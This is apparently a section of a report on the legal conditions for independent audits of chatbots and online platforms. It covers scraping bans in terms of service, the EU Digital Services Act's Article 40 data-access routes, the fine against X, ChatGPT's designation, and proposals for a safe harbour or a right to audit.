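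Companies also typically prohibit attempts to get around their safeguards, and queries that test for dangerous answers may look like such attempts. If the company closes the account partway through the audit, the auditor may be unable to collect the rest of the data, and opening a new account may break the terms again.

Platforms also change their terms of service. TikTok's terms allowed non-commercial scraping in 2021 but prohibited all automated extraction by the end of 2022. Auditors should save a dated copy of the terms with their data so that readers can judge the study by the rules in force at the time.

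### Access for researchers in the European Union

In the European Union, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers two legal routes to some of this data. It applies to platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large.

| | Article 40(4) | Article 40(12) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Internal data that the public can't see | Data publicly accessible on the service |
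| Who can use it | Researchers vetted by a national authority | Eligible researchers without formal vetting, including those at nonprofits |
| Permitted purpose | Studying systemic risks in the Union and measures against them | Studying systemic risks in the Union |

Systemic risks include threats to elections, public health and fundamental rights. A study of how chatbots answer German women with unwanted pregnancies would probably qualify, but a study of abortion law in North Dakota probably would not.

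The first route needed detailed rules, known as a delegated act, which took effect on 29 October 2025. National authorities called Digital Services Coordinators assess the researchers and their projects. If they approve, the company must comply, according to the European Commission's *New measures unlock access to data from largest online platforms* (2025). AlgorithmWatch is investigating through this route whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites.

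The second route has already led to the Commission's first penalty under the Act. On 5 December 2025 it fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million for three breaches (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). Two concerned paid blue checkmarks and X's archive of advertisements. The third was that X's terms banned researchers from scraping public information and its application process put further obstacles in their way. The Commission also objected to slow reviews and tight quotas, according to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*.

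In July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan to comply with the Digital Services Act. Among other changes, X's terms will no longer prohibit eligible researchers from scraping public data. X has six months, until January 2027, to carry out the plan, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). A board of national regulators had considered the plan insufficient, mainly because of its arrangements for auditing the changes. The fine is still in dispute, and in September the US government announced that it would join the legal challenge, as Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports.

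Tech Policy Press' *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* points out that removing a contractual ban does not guarantee access. The Digital Services Act doesn't define "publicly accessible", and Meta has changed its definition three times since launching its API for researchers.

Researchers may be able to go to court themselves instead of waiting for the Commission. A Berlin court ruled that Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act gives them their own right to the data, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*. Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act* that the EU's own courts have yet to settle whether private parties can enforce the Act.

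### Whether these rights cover chatbots

The European Commission designated its first chatbot under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026, when it classed ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*), so in December 2026 researchers can't yet use Article 40 to demand data about ChatGPT. By mid-October the Commission had designated no other services since August, so a separate chatbot such as Claude remained outside these rules. Google's AI summaries are covered because they are part of its search engine.

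Even for ChatGPT, the designation depends on its search function, and many conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine say the status of the chat function is unsettled. They see a case for treating it as a "related system", which would require OpenAI to include it when assessing the risks of its service.

It is also unclear which chatbot data counts as public. Unlike a post on X, a chatbot's answer does not exist until someone asks for it, and only that person sees it. OpenAI could therefore argue that answers are private output rather than publicly accessible data. A Verfassungsblog (2025) post on the Act argues that "publicly accessible data" covers any information the public can access. On that reading, answers that anyone could get by asking should qualify. This seems to fit the Act's purpose better, since researchers could otherwise study almost none of a chatbot's answers.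 Neither the Commission nor a court appears to have decided the point.

### A safe harbour or a right to audit

American researchers have mostly asked for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish them for good-faith research if they follow certain rules. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill US senators proposed in 2021, would have protected people who collected public information from platforms, provided they safeguarded privacy.

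In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a legal and a technical protection for research on AI. Under the legal protection, companies would agree not to sue researchers who test their systems in good faith and report problems responsibly. The technical protection would keep companies from suspending these researchers' accounts for the testing, and independent reviewers could help decide who qualifies. Some companies already promised not to pursue people who look for security flaws, but these promises often left out research on bias or harmful answers. The technical protection would probably matter more to a scraping audit, because researchers are far more likely to lose an account than to be sued.

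Sandvig wants a legal right to audit, which would explicitly allow such research and stop companies from forbidding it in their terms of service. Some legal scholars find a basis for this right in the freedom to seek information under the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The practical argument is that a company should not be able to choose who examines it. Official audits don't fully solve that problem, because the company pays the auditor. In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) examined the first such audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok under the Digital Services Act. They found inconsistent methods and little technical depth, partly because the auditors used techniques developed for financial reporting. They recommend also testing how the algorithms behave.

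Companies restrict scraping for reasons of privacy, security and cost. Privacy is a strong reason on a social network, where a script can copy what millions of people have written about themselves, but a weak one when an auditor sends invented questions to a chatbot. Security is a better reason for AI companies, since a rival can send large numbers of queries to copy a model, and a criminal can use them to look for ways around its safeguards. Either may look like an audit to the company. Cost matters mainly on free interfaces, and a limit on the number of queries would deal with it.

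These reasons make a stronger case for conditions on automated access, such as registration, query limits and secure storage, than for a complete ban. Someone has to decide who meets them. Urman and colleagues helped students apply for Twitter's academic API with nearly identical applications, and Twitter accepted some and rejected others without explanation. They also warn that researchers may not always serve the public, because researchers build careers on exclusive data and may want to keep it from one another. Both problems are reasons to give the decision to a public authority with published criteria, as Article 40(4) does, rather than to the company or other researchers.
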